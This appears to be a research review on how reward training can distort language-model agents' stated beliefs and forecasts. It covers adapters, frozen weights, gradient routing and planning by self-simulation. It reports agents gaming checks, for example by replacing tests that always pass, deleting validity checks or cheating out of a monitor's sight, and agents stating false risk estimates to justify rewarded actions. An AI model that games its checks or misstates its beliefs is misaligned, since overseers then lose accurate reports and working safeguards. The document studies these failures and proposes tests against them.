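The belief lines did not become more accurate overall. On visual puzzles that the models had not trained on, the share of lines that listed exactly the answers still possible fell in all three models, for example from 82.4% to 75.0% in Qwen3.5-4B. On new rounds of the training games, this share rose in one model and fell in two. One reason is that the trained agents gathered more evidence and so reached later positions that the untrained agents rarely reached. In positions that both reached with several answers still possible, the trained agents' lines were exact more often.

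The trained agents also followed their belief lines when the lines were wrong. In three tabletop games, including the one with the cups, when the line named a single answer, the agents gave an answer on 78.5% of turns with insufficient evidence and 78.6% of turns with sufficient evidence. A monitor could therefore use the line to predict when the agent would stop, but could not assume the line was right.

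Rewarding only accurate belief lines left Qwen3-VL-4B at 24.6% on new rounds of the training games, almost the same as before training, whereas rewarding actions raised its score to 36.2%. In a smaller training run, adding the reward for belief lines to the reward for actions raised the share of exact lines from 39% to 57% but left accuracy on the games almost unchanged. The agent had become much less cautious. When its belief line named one answer too early, it committed to an answer 95% of the time, up from 44%.

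As in the results of Sun and colleagues, forming an accurate belief and acting on it responded to different rewards. But in these games, stating a false belief earned no extra reward. When it does, as in the file example, an agent can make its stated belief match its actions by changing what it states.

### Rewarding beliefs alongside task success

In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent's beliefs in addition to giving it task reward. They used their method, ReBel, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on household tasks in a text game and on online shopping. At each step, the agent writes down facts about its surroundings, such as where an object is, then reasons and acts. A program checks the facts that the next observation can confirm or refute, and the share confirmed becomes an extra reward. If a fact can be checked only later, the credit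 goes to the step where the agent wrote it.

Despite the paper's title, ReBel keeps the task reward, and both rewards train the beliefs, reasoning and actions in the same network, so the predictor has no separate training signal. A false belief that helps with the task could still increase the total reward if the task reward outweighed the penalty for inaccuracy or if no later observation exposed the error. The agent's actions also determine which facts can be checked, so it could raise its score by looking where it already knows what it will find.

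ReBel also compares each step with other steps at which the agent stated the same beliefs. This distinguishes a bad action from a wrong belief, but it would not remove the incentive to state a false estimate in the file example. Samples that state the same estimate there all earn the same reward, so comparing them gives none an advantage. ReBel also compares whole episodes, which still favours the samples with the false estimate. Only the reward for accurate beliefs could counter that, and only if the program could find out whether the file had been in use.

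Tang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. On the household tasks, success rose from 60.9% with GRPO to 78.1% when the agent wrote down its beliefs, and to 93.0% when training also compared steps with the same beliefs. Adding a reward for accurate beliefs raised it to 96.9%, but this 3.9-point gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing beliefs down and comparing steps that shared them. Higher task success also doesn't show that the beliefs became more accurate.

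### When training on reactions instils a belief

Training on behaviour can also change beliefs that the training data rarely states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 340 replies written from one belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am capable", but the replies almost never named that belief. They trained adapters on these fixed replies with supervised learning and no reward.

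Wu and colleagues then tested the models on questions about other things, such as why an event had happened or what the person would do next. For each question, they compared six replies, each expressing a different belief, and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. The share of these most probable replies that expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%. Much of the increase remained when they replaced the training prompt with a standard assistant prompt.

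The change also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7–16 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite belief. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. Its factual knowledge was largely intact, but it behaved as if it trusted that knowledge less. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only this kind of pattern in responses.

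When an agent has to follow rules, its beliefs about its own ability can matter as much as its beliefs about the facts. If it must ask for help whenever it cannot judge a risk, training it on confident reactions might make it ask less often, even if its risk estimates stay the same.

A single belief could account for every reply in each of Wu and colleagues' training sets, which may be one reason that training changed the model's beliefs there but hardly did in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. The effect weakened more when Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies with ones written from a different belief than when they replaced them with neutral ones. In Sun and colleagues' decision-only training, the right action changed with the evidence and the costs, so no single false belief could account for all the rewarded actions.

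A file agent that earns a reward for every deletion is more like the models that Wu and colleagues trained, because the belief that files are rarely in use would explain every rewarded deletion. Reinforcement learning might produce a weaker belief of this kind than supervised training, since it tends to change a network less. Researchers could test this by rewarding the hail model for staying silent whatever the weather, then asking it for the chance of hail.

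## Tests of freezing or restricting the trainable weights

Developers can't always avoid rewards that sometimes favour a false belief, but they can limit what training on those rewards can change. The mildest limit is a penalty that still lets every weight change. The strictest freezes the language model and trains a small controller around it. A tight limit may also stop the agent from learning its task, so a useful test measures both how well the agent learns the task and how much the model retains of what it already knew.

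### Penalties on drift

Forward KL is a reversed form of the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference model's text, so it grows when the new model stops giving answers that the reference model gave. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two penalties in Qwen3 models trained first on math and then, with GRPO, on general chat.

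In the table below, 100 for math means the model kept all the skill it had before chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as it did without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score reached without a penalty. The column headings give the number of weights in billions.

| Penalty | 0.6B: math | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: math | 1.7B: chat | 4B: math | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
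| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Usual | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

The usual penalty protected math poorly in the larger models, and in the largest it did worse than no penalty at all. The scale exaggerates this difference if accuracy fell only slightly without a penalty. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 78% without the penalty, a fall from 80% to about 71% with the penalty would score −340.

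CoKL, the paper's own method, is a forward penalty that applies only to the relative probabilities of different correct answers, so it does not penalize the model for giving fewer wrong answers, as the usual penalty does. If the reference model is right 40% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy under the usual penalty at β = 0.5 is right only 83% of the time.

An agent's developers could similarly penalise changes in the model's answers to a set of factual questions, such as which files are in use, without penalising changes in its commands. The agent might still learn to answer these questions honestly but give false estimates during a clean-up.

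Other tests show less need for a penalty. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO did not increase forgetting over a sequence of tasks, although training became unstable towards the end.

KL divergence is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math, with and without adapters. Safety and helpfulness both declined as the divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 per token. But in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence was sometimes associated with less forgetting, though each comparison included only six trained models.

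### Freezing layers

Developers can freeze whole layers during training. Most language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a supervised experiment that trained a model on some facts it could already recall and others it couldn't, then measured its recall of facts left out of training.

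| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Freezing everything except attention protected the other facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It retained even more of the other facts when every weight was trainable and the data contained nothing new. The content of the training therefore mattered at least as much as which layers it could change. An agent's task reward usually teaches few new facts, so even without freezing it may do little damage to most of what the model already knows. A reward that favours "this file is idle" is an exception because it teaches a claim about the world.

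Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, froze the attention layers instead and taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts. He measured retention by the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 25%. Training all the weights cut this score from 57.7% to 26.3%, and freezing attention left it at 35.6%. When he also froze about a third of the feed-forward weights, choosing those whose changes would disturb the network's activity most, the score was 50.2%. Freezing a random third instead gave 42.6%. The model still learned about 99% of the new facts in every case. Aguilar used a high learning rate to make retention harder, so ordinary training would probably lower the score less.

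The choice of which weights to train seems to matter less in reinforcement learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that training a random 1% or less of the weights can match or beat training all of them. If almost any random 1% can learn a task, a developer cannot protect the world model by finding the "policy weights" and freezing the rest. Layer depth may matter more. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that freezing the later layers of a vision-language model during GRPO removed the gains, whereas freezing the early layers did not.

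### Adapters

An adapter leaves all the original weights frozen. Where a frozen matrix W turns an input x into Wx, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the output with an adapter as

Wx + (α/r) BAx

A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank. B expands these back to the full width, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix's size.

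Training a small adapter is enough for many tasks. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compares kinds of adapter for Qwen3-8B under GRPO. In one run, a rank-8 adapter with 22 million weights scored 78.1% on a set of hard math problems, full training scored 77.3%, and an adapter variant called DoRA scored 84.0%. Over three runs, DoRA averaged 74.4% and full training 73.2%, a difference much smaller than the spread of 8 to 11 points between runs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* describes research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured adapters matched full training with about two-thirds of the computation.

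Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, used supervised learning to train the small language model BERT on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full training and 0.6 points with an adapter. But the fully trained model had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the model with the adapter must have learned less of each task to begin with. Forgetting fell sharply only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. With 93% frozen, the model forgot about as much as it did under full training.

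Training an adapter doesn't always cause less forgetting than full training. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), an adapter used to teach a model Brazilian clinical guidelines learned less than full training and forgot more, with its largest losses in following instructions. One explanation is that adapters can add strong new directions, largely unrelated to those the base model uses, that interfere with other tasks. Training few weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Developers can also combine adapters with other limits. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a well-chosen KL penalty greatly reduces forgetting and that its methods also work with adapters.

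### A handful of trained numbers

Reinforcement learning can work with far smaller updates. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which breaks each frozen matrix into its main directions and trains only a few numbers, which scale fixed, random recombinations of those directions. Many layers can share the same numbers, so an update to the whole network can consist of a single trained number.

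With GRPO, 13 trained numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same size reached only 83%. Some of the gain may have come from the format of the answers, because the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same benchmark in a second set-up. In that set-up, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the results of six math tests:

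| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2% |

Llama models improved less from such small updates. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and learn only a different style, such as writing longer answers. They tested only math and did not test what other knowledge the models retained.

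Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits, far too little to store a separate false estimate for each of thousands of files. But a general bias can be stored in a single number. Subtracting 3 from the log-odds that each file is in use would turn 30% into 2%, and would bring every estimate of up to 50% under the 5% limit. Keeping an update very small therefore protects a model's store of particular facts much better than the overall level of its estimates.

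Steering vectors are similarly simple. Each is a list of numbers that the system adds to a layer's activity, whatever the input. In a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, one vector per layer makes 131,072 numbers in total, as many as in a rank-16 adapter on a single matrix. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only the vectors matched training the full model on standard math benchmarks.

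*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) studied how such steering vectors work after reinforcement learning. The vector in the last layer mainly made answers more likely to start with words such as "To" or "Step". The vector in the layer before favoured words and symbols that structure a solution. Neither effect looks like a change in what the model treats as true. But Du and colleagues switched a model's answers between "true" and "false" by adding a single direction to its activity, so a steering vector could probably be trained to do the same by rewarding false verdicts.

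### Sending updates to disposable weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how developers can control where a model learns particular things, instead of limiting how much it learns. Ward, Hu and colleagues applied this method to a frozen Qwen3-8B with two added adapters, one to keep and one to discard, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

The model solved number puzzles by writing a solution and a program to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the check that it had used each number only once, or by solving an easier puzzle. A monitor could detect only replaced tests. Samples it flagged updated only the disposable adapter, while all other samples updated both adapters. To make sure the permanent adapter also worked alone, Ward and colleagues trained it by itself on a separate coding task.

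When flagged samples were only penalised, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the check on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, but almost never after the disposable one was removed. With that adapter removed, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training on a version of the puzzles that left no way to cheat. Without routing, removing one of the two adapters still left cheating at about 22%, so the drop in cheating did not come merely from discarding some of the trained weights.

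The penalty failed because it rewards behaviour that the check cannot detect. Checking the file agent's statements against its actions can fail for the same reason. Routing does not change the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding the monitor.

Ward and colleagues also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using recorded sessions of coding agents. About half of the sessions involved cheating, and a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time and a model with two adapters but no routing about 80%. They trained only one model per method.

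For the file agent, developers could flag samples in which the agent gave a low estimate for a file that records show was in use. The disposable adapter might then absorb a general tendency to underestimate, including in cases that nobody could check. However, Ward and colleagues measured cheating and problem-solving, not factual knowledge. They also say the method can fail if the agent soon does nothing but cheat, because it then produces no honest samples to learn from, or if useful skills end up in the discarded adapter.

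### A trained controller around a frozen model

The strictest approach freezes the whole language model and uses reward to train a separate controller, which decides what the model reads, when it runs or what happens to its output. In *ReMaRL* (2026), the frozen model writes by filling in blanks in any order. A small policy trained with GRPO chooses which blanks to fill and which words to erase and refill, and it earns reward when the final answer is correct.

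*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Harness-R1, which uses GRPO to train a second model to edit the harness of a frozen agent. The reward comes from running the agent again with the edited harness.

An agent can lose abilities when its harness is edited, even if its weights are frozen. Liu and colleagues cite a test of GUARD, a method that weighs the tasks a harness edit fixes against those it breaks before accepting it. On 236 tasks in five domains, the agent averaged 65.8% with its original harness and 66.5% with GUARD. When the system always adopted the edit that scored best in its group, the average fell to 56.1%. The model's stored knowledge was the same in all three cases, but the agent used it less effectively with the worst harness.

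A controller can also distort the predictions it receives. Suppose the frozen model gives an estimate below 5% in one out of ten samples. A controller that can query it ten times and use any of the answers will get at least one such estimate about 65% of the time. It could also learn to describe the file as "an old leftover" before querying the model. To prevent this, developers would have to fix the wording of the question and the number of samples, and keep the controller from writing the evidence the model sees.

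A controller that acts only after the model has finished cannot distort that model's answer in this way. In robotics, *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to add a small correction to each action of a frozen policy. A similar controller for the file agent could choose whether to delete but could not alter the 30% estimate. It could still ignore the estimate, so ordinary code would have to enforce the limit.

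### Why frozen weights can still give altered predictions

An adapter leaves the frozen weights unchanged but can change the activations computed with them. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. An adapter that adds to this total in an early layer therefore changes the input to every later layer. A frozen layer that helped produce an estimate of 30% before the adapter was added can help produce an estimate of 2% afterward.

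Aguilar tested freezing in an image classifier, where he could cut the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones. He froze 70% of the neurons, chosen for their contribution to the network. With the connections cut, the classifier kept 57.3% accuracy on its old task after learning a new one, much more than when he chose the frozen neurons at random. With the connections intact, freezing the chosen neurons preserved less accuracy than freezing random ones. Freezing protected the old calculation only when training could not change its inputs. A transformer's layers share a residual stream, so developers cannot easily isolate a set of neurons in this way.

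Adapters changed models' answers to factual questions in experiments by Ma and Hewitt and by Sun and colleagues, which rewarded accuracy. A reward that favours false estimates could presumably train an adapter to make answers less accurate. If an agent makes its predictions with the adapter switched on, its world model and policy therefore share both weights and a training signal, even though the original weights are frozen.

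Removing the adapter restores the original predictor exactly, so developers can switch between the original and adapted versions without storing a second full model. *Tina* (2025) points out this advantage for models trained to reason. Storing the adapter separately avoids the rounding errors that can remain after merging it into the weights and later subtracting it.

### Comparing answers with and without the adapter

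A tester could use this switch to find out whether reward has changed an agent's predictions:

1. Train one adapter on the agent's normal task, such as freeing disk space, and a second with a different goal, such as preserving data.
2. Collect several hundred moments from the agent's logs at which it had to estimate a risk and for which records show what was true.
3. At each moment, ask for the probability with the first adapter, with the second and with neither. Keep the preceding text the same, and ask several times to measure random variation.
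4. Repeat the questions with the agent's own writing removed, so that only the task and the tools' output remain.
5. Put the frozen model's estimate in place of the agent's, switch the first adapter back on and see whether the agent still deletes the file.

Suppose the frozen model estimates, on average, a 30% chance that a file is in use, and the model with the clean-up adapter estimates 12%. If 29% of the files were actually in use, training has distorted the estimates, but if 13% were, the agent has learned something useful about these files. An average near 12% from the second adapter would suggest that both agents had learned the same thing about files, while 45% would suggest that each agent's estimates had shifted to suit its reward.

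The repeated questions matter because language models' results vary a good deal between identical runs. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of seven models on difficult coding tasks, in which rerunning an agent changed a median of 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness had the same median effect.

Removing the agent's own writing matters because the frozen model would otherwise read the trained model's notes. If those notes describe the file as "an old leftover", both versions may answer 2%, and comparing them will not reveal the distortion. A safeguard that applied the 5% limit to the frozen model's estimate would have the same problem, since reward could train the agent to write notes that lower that estimate. The frozen model is only a point of comparison, because it may predict what people would write instead of what is true.

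Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure. Ward and colleagues switched adapters on and off, but they scored cheating and puzzle-solving rather than stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues came closer by comparing stated probabilities before and after decision-only training, but a false estimate could never have earned more reward in their experiment. Apparently nobody has published the full comparison for an agent that can earn more by underestimating a risk. It would require little more than two ordinary training runs and a set of files whose status is known.

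## Agents that plan by asking the same model to simulate outcomes

An agent can also use its predictions more deliberately without further training. Before each action, its harness prompts the language model to predict the result of several candidate actions, then picks the one with the best predicted result. Prediction becomes a separate step, but it relies on the same weights used to choose actions, and the prompt for that step often states the agent's goal.

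### One network in two roles

A text world model takes a described state and an action and writes the state that follows, such as a web page, a terminal's output or a customer's reply. In the simplest case, it is the agent's own network with a different prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes this as

P(o′ | s, a) = π(o′ | c(s), a)

The left side is the predicted probability of observing o′ after taking action a in state s. On the right, π is the network that also chooses the actions, and c(s) is a prompt describing the state. The predictor and the policy differ only in their prompts. A real state is often too large to fit in a prompt, so c(s) may leave out the detail that determines what happens next.

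*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes an early example, a 2023 system called RAP. One model proposes steps and predicts the state after each. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly extends a promising sequence of steps, scores the result and uses that score to update its estimates of the earlier steps. The score combines how likely the model was to propose the step, how confident it is in the predicted state and how it rates the step when asked. On block-stacking puzzles, a model with 33 billion weights using this search beat GPT-4 reasoning step by step. But all three parts of the score come from the model that proposed the steps, so a mistaken belief can affect the proposal, the forecast and the score.

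WebDreamer, a web agent, prompts GPT-4o to describe the page each candidate action would lead to, scores the descriptions and takes the action with the highest score. This lets it compare actions without trying them on a live website, where some cannot be undone.

### One decision on a web page

Suppose an agent has to cancel a hotel booking but may not give up any of the customer's money without approval. The booking page has a "Cancel booking" button, a "Change dates" button and a link to the booking terms. The model proposes clicking each one as a possible next action.

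The harness then prompts the model separately for each possible click, giving it a description of the page, to predict what will appear next. The model predicts that "Cancel booking" will open a confirmation box offering a full refund, that "Change dates" will open a calendar, and that the link will show the refund conditions. In another prompt, the model scores how far each predicted page would advance the task, giving 0.9 to the confirmation box, 0.1 to the calendar and 0.5 to the conditions. Ordinary code picks the option with the highest score and clicks "Cancel booking". The cycle would normally start again from the page that actually appears.

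If the website cancels immediately and keeps the deposit, the agent has broken its rule because of a bad forecast. A written forecast also hides how uncertain the model is. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that simulation reveals uncertainty only through differences between samples, and can miss unlikely outcomes. If the model gives a lost deposit a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten simulated pages will show it. The paper therefore proposes adding a separate model, alongside the language model that acts, to output beliefs about the current state directly.

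### Three degrees of coupling

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* distinguishes three ways of connecting a text world model to a policy. When one prompted model does both jobs, developers don't need to run a second model, and both roles describe states in the same terms. But both roles also use the same weights, so earlier training affects both. If reward has taught the file agent to write "2%", the same network may give that false estimate when asked to simulate a deletion.

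A shared network can instead have a separate prompt or adapter for each role. The roles still share a way of describing states, and developers can give each its own training signal, but they have to balance the two objectives if both change the shared weights. Training one role need not overwrite the other, since *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* found that training for prediction and for action changed a network's outputs in nearly perpendicular directions.

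When the simulator and the policy are fully separate models, developers can improve and test the simulator independently and use it with many agents. They can also more easily keep task reward from influencing the simulator. But they have to run two models, and a small mismatch in how the models describe states can make the forecasts less useful without causing any visible error.

### How accurate and useful the simulations are

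The simulator's accuracy depends heavily on whether developers have trained it. The survey reports that fine-tuned models predict the next state with about 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a game about simple experiments. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models without training them, and the models predicted only 0.4–7.6% of observations exactly in the same games.

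Exact matching is a harsh test because a model that has never played a game has not learned its standard phrases. When the simulator also received similar past transitions and rules drawn from its own mistakes, Gemma-4-26B's score in ALFWorld rose from 3.6% to 53%, so much of the original shortfall probably came from unfamiliarity with the game's wording and conventions.

Even small errors add up over a long plan. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step plan will be entirely right 74% of the time. At 75% accuracy per step, a five-step plan will be entirely right 24% of the time. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models were fairly good at identifying the next state of a computer interface but got much worse when they had to plan a full procedure.

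The errors grow fastest when outcomes depend on other people's choices. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. The paper scored predicted boards with partial credit for each unit. Five steps ahead, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that was given everyone's orders scored 94% when it built on its own predictions and 98% when it received the true board before each step. When it was given only its own player's orders, these scores were 55% and 87%.

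Better forecasts can help an agent choose. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues, perfect forecasts made an agent's actions more accurate, and noisy ones made them less accurate than no forecasts at all. They then gave agents forecasts from the simulator with memory, using the same model for both roles. In one version, the agent saw a forecast only if the simulator had given its words a high enough average probability. This table shows the share of tasks that one type of agent solved in at least one of five attempts:

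| Model and game | No forecasts | All forecasts | Confident forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

The largest gain was seven tasks out of 90, and GPT-5.4-mini did not clearly benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already work out the effects of most actions when it chooses them. The filter measures the model's confidence in the wording of a forecast, so a false forecast that the model is sure of will still reach the agent.

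Deciding when to simulate may help as much as simulating well. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide at each turn whether to plan, and to write proposed actions and predicted states in one chain of reasoning. Their 30-billion-parameter model performed about as well as some systems more than 20 times its size, and used at least a quarter fewer reasoning tokens than comparable agents. Reinforcement learning increased the average length of its plans by 22.8% but hardly changed how often it planned. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, not on whether the predicted states came true, so the longer plans don't show that the model's forecasts improved.

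Agents don't always use a simulator well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) finds that they seldom call it and often misread the result, partly because they ask for unclear simulations. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which tests simulators that produce video, finds that planning improved significantly only when the simulated scenes contained information the planner could act on, however realistic they looked.

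### Whether the goal changes the forecast

The hotel agent's forecast should depend on the page and the click, not on whether the agent's goal is to cancel, but the simulator often has the goal in its context. Zhang and colleagues include the task in the simulator's prompt, and in Deng and colleagues' chain of reasoning, the forecast comes after both the task and the proposed action. Several studies have looked at related effects, but no published study seems to have varied only the goal in the simulator's prompt.

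Ni and colleagues come closest to measuring over-optimism. They had an agent play Diplomacy inside a simulator that received only the agent's own orders, then replayed those orders in the real game. The agent succeeded more often when fine-tuned simulators or GPT-6-Sol simulated the game than in the real game, and the replayed plans did far worse than plans made in the real game. When the agent chose the best of several candidate moves, giving it more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the real one.

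Selection alone can make a planner over-optimistic, just as a search for the best action can pick out a guardrail's mistakes. If ten moves are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the move with the highest prediction will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. The simulators' task was to predict the next board, so the experiment shows that a planner can be over-optimistic even when its simulator hasn't been told what counts as success.

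In another test, they changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next board. The fine-tuned simulators still predicted a difference in more than half of these cases, but in only about 30% when they were also given the other players' orders. Orders are secret, so changing one player's order cannot change anyone else's in the same round. The simulators may have predicted the other players' orders inconsistently, or used the agent's order as evidence about them, as in the self-delusion described earlier.

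*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds, across ten leading models, that a model often rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, most of all when the model has just generated it. This finding is about ratings of actions, not predictions of the next state, but a planner uses both. It may therefore help to simulate and score each action in a new prompt, as in the hotel example, instead of in the conversation where the model proposed it.

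Agents also overestimate their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, so the purpose stated in a prompt can change a forecast. But that instruction changes how the model examines the work, and might also change which answer it favours.

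*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. The score is the stated probability of success minus the probability of success implied by the answer about failure. Fourteen models scored 4.2 to 16.6 points above zero, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model scores 15 whether it answers 60% for success and 55% for failure or the reverse. An extremely optimistic model that answers 99% for success and 1% for failure scores 0. The results show more directly that most models give the two outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The hotel agent could therefore make different decisions depending on whether it asks "Will the customer get a refund?" or "Will the customer lose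 money?" Addressing the model as the person in the scenario changed the results by less than 2 points in two models, but this does not test the effect of giving an agent a goal.

Training data can also bias a simulator toward predicting success. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a video model was instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video showed the robot lifting it. The paper attributes this to training data in which robots mostly succeed. A language model trained on many guides to cancelling bookings might similarly predict that a cancellation will go smoothly, whatever the model's goal.

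Using one network for both roles also means that the simulator can repeat the policy's mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong about what 10% of buttons do. If an equally accurate simulator makes independent mistakes, both will be wrong about 1% of buttons. If the simulator is the same network and repeats every mistake, the figure stays at 10%. Separate models trained on similar text would probably fall in between.

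Giving every role the same facts can have a similar effect. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, without further training, to propose actions, simulate them and judge the results, and gives it the same list of learned facts at each step. These facts accounted for most of the agent's improvement, but a false one could mislead all three steps. The agent keeps a new fact only if it makes the simulator's predictions more accurate on the episode just finished. This check should remove many errors, but not a false generalisation that happens to fit that episode.

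### The missing test

Researchers could directly test whether a goal changes the simulator's predictions by using a few hundred copies of web pages, where they can click every button and record the result. For each click, they would ask the simulator for the probability of an outcome such as a lost deposit. The prompts would differ only in the goal, which might be to cancel the booking or to protect the customer's money, and some prompts would give no goal. A real request can be evidence about the page, since a customer who asks to cancel may have checked the terms. The researchers should therefore assign the goals at random and tell the model that they did.

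Researchers could run three tests without training a model. As in the comparison of adapters, they would repeat each question to measure noise and check whether the average answer shifts with the goal, for example from 18% when the goal is to cancel to 36% when it is to protect the customer's money. They could then show the model the same click, sometimes as its own proposal and sometimes as another model's. They could also check whether the simulator repeats the proposer's mistakes more often than a different, equally accurate model does.

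If the goal did distort forecasts, the obvious remedy would be to leave it out of the simulator's prompt. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes a game-playing agent built this way. One model plays every role, but the simulator's prompt contains only the state, the action and a set of written rules. When the model evaluates how promising a state is, its prompt also includes a strategy book. After training, the agent won 54% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 26% for an untrained model that received the true rules. But Wang and colleagues trained the shared weights on wins, and the model derived its rules from records that included rewards, so the goal could still influence the simulator. They did not test whether it did.

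Leaving out the goal could also make forecasts less useful, because the simulator may omit details the agent needs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes predicted shopping pages that closely resembled the real ones but omitted the product the agent was looking for. The harness could instead ask the simulator a specific question, such as what fee information the page will show, without revealing which answer would help the agent.

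### World models written as code

A language model can also write the world model as a program, which then makes the predictions. *TESS* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) does this for simulated household tasks. For each type of action, such as opening something, a model writes one Python function that checks whether the action is possible and another that updates the described state. A search algorithm then uses these functions to look for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Xu and colleagues chose code because calling a language model at every step of the search would take more compute and could introduce made-up results.

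With a GPT model, TESS completed 85.1% of tasks in the main test, compared with 75.5% for the best other method that didn't fine-tune its model. In tests with unfamiliar objects, the figures were 71.4% and 47.8%. On unfamiliar types of task, it did no better than the best alternative. TESS also uses a language model to translate instructions, explore the home and narrow the search, so these differences do not measure the benefit of code alone.

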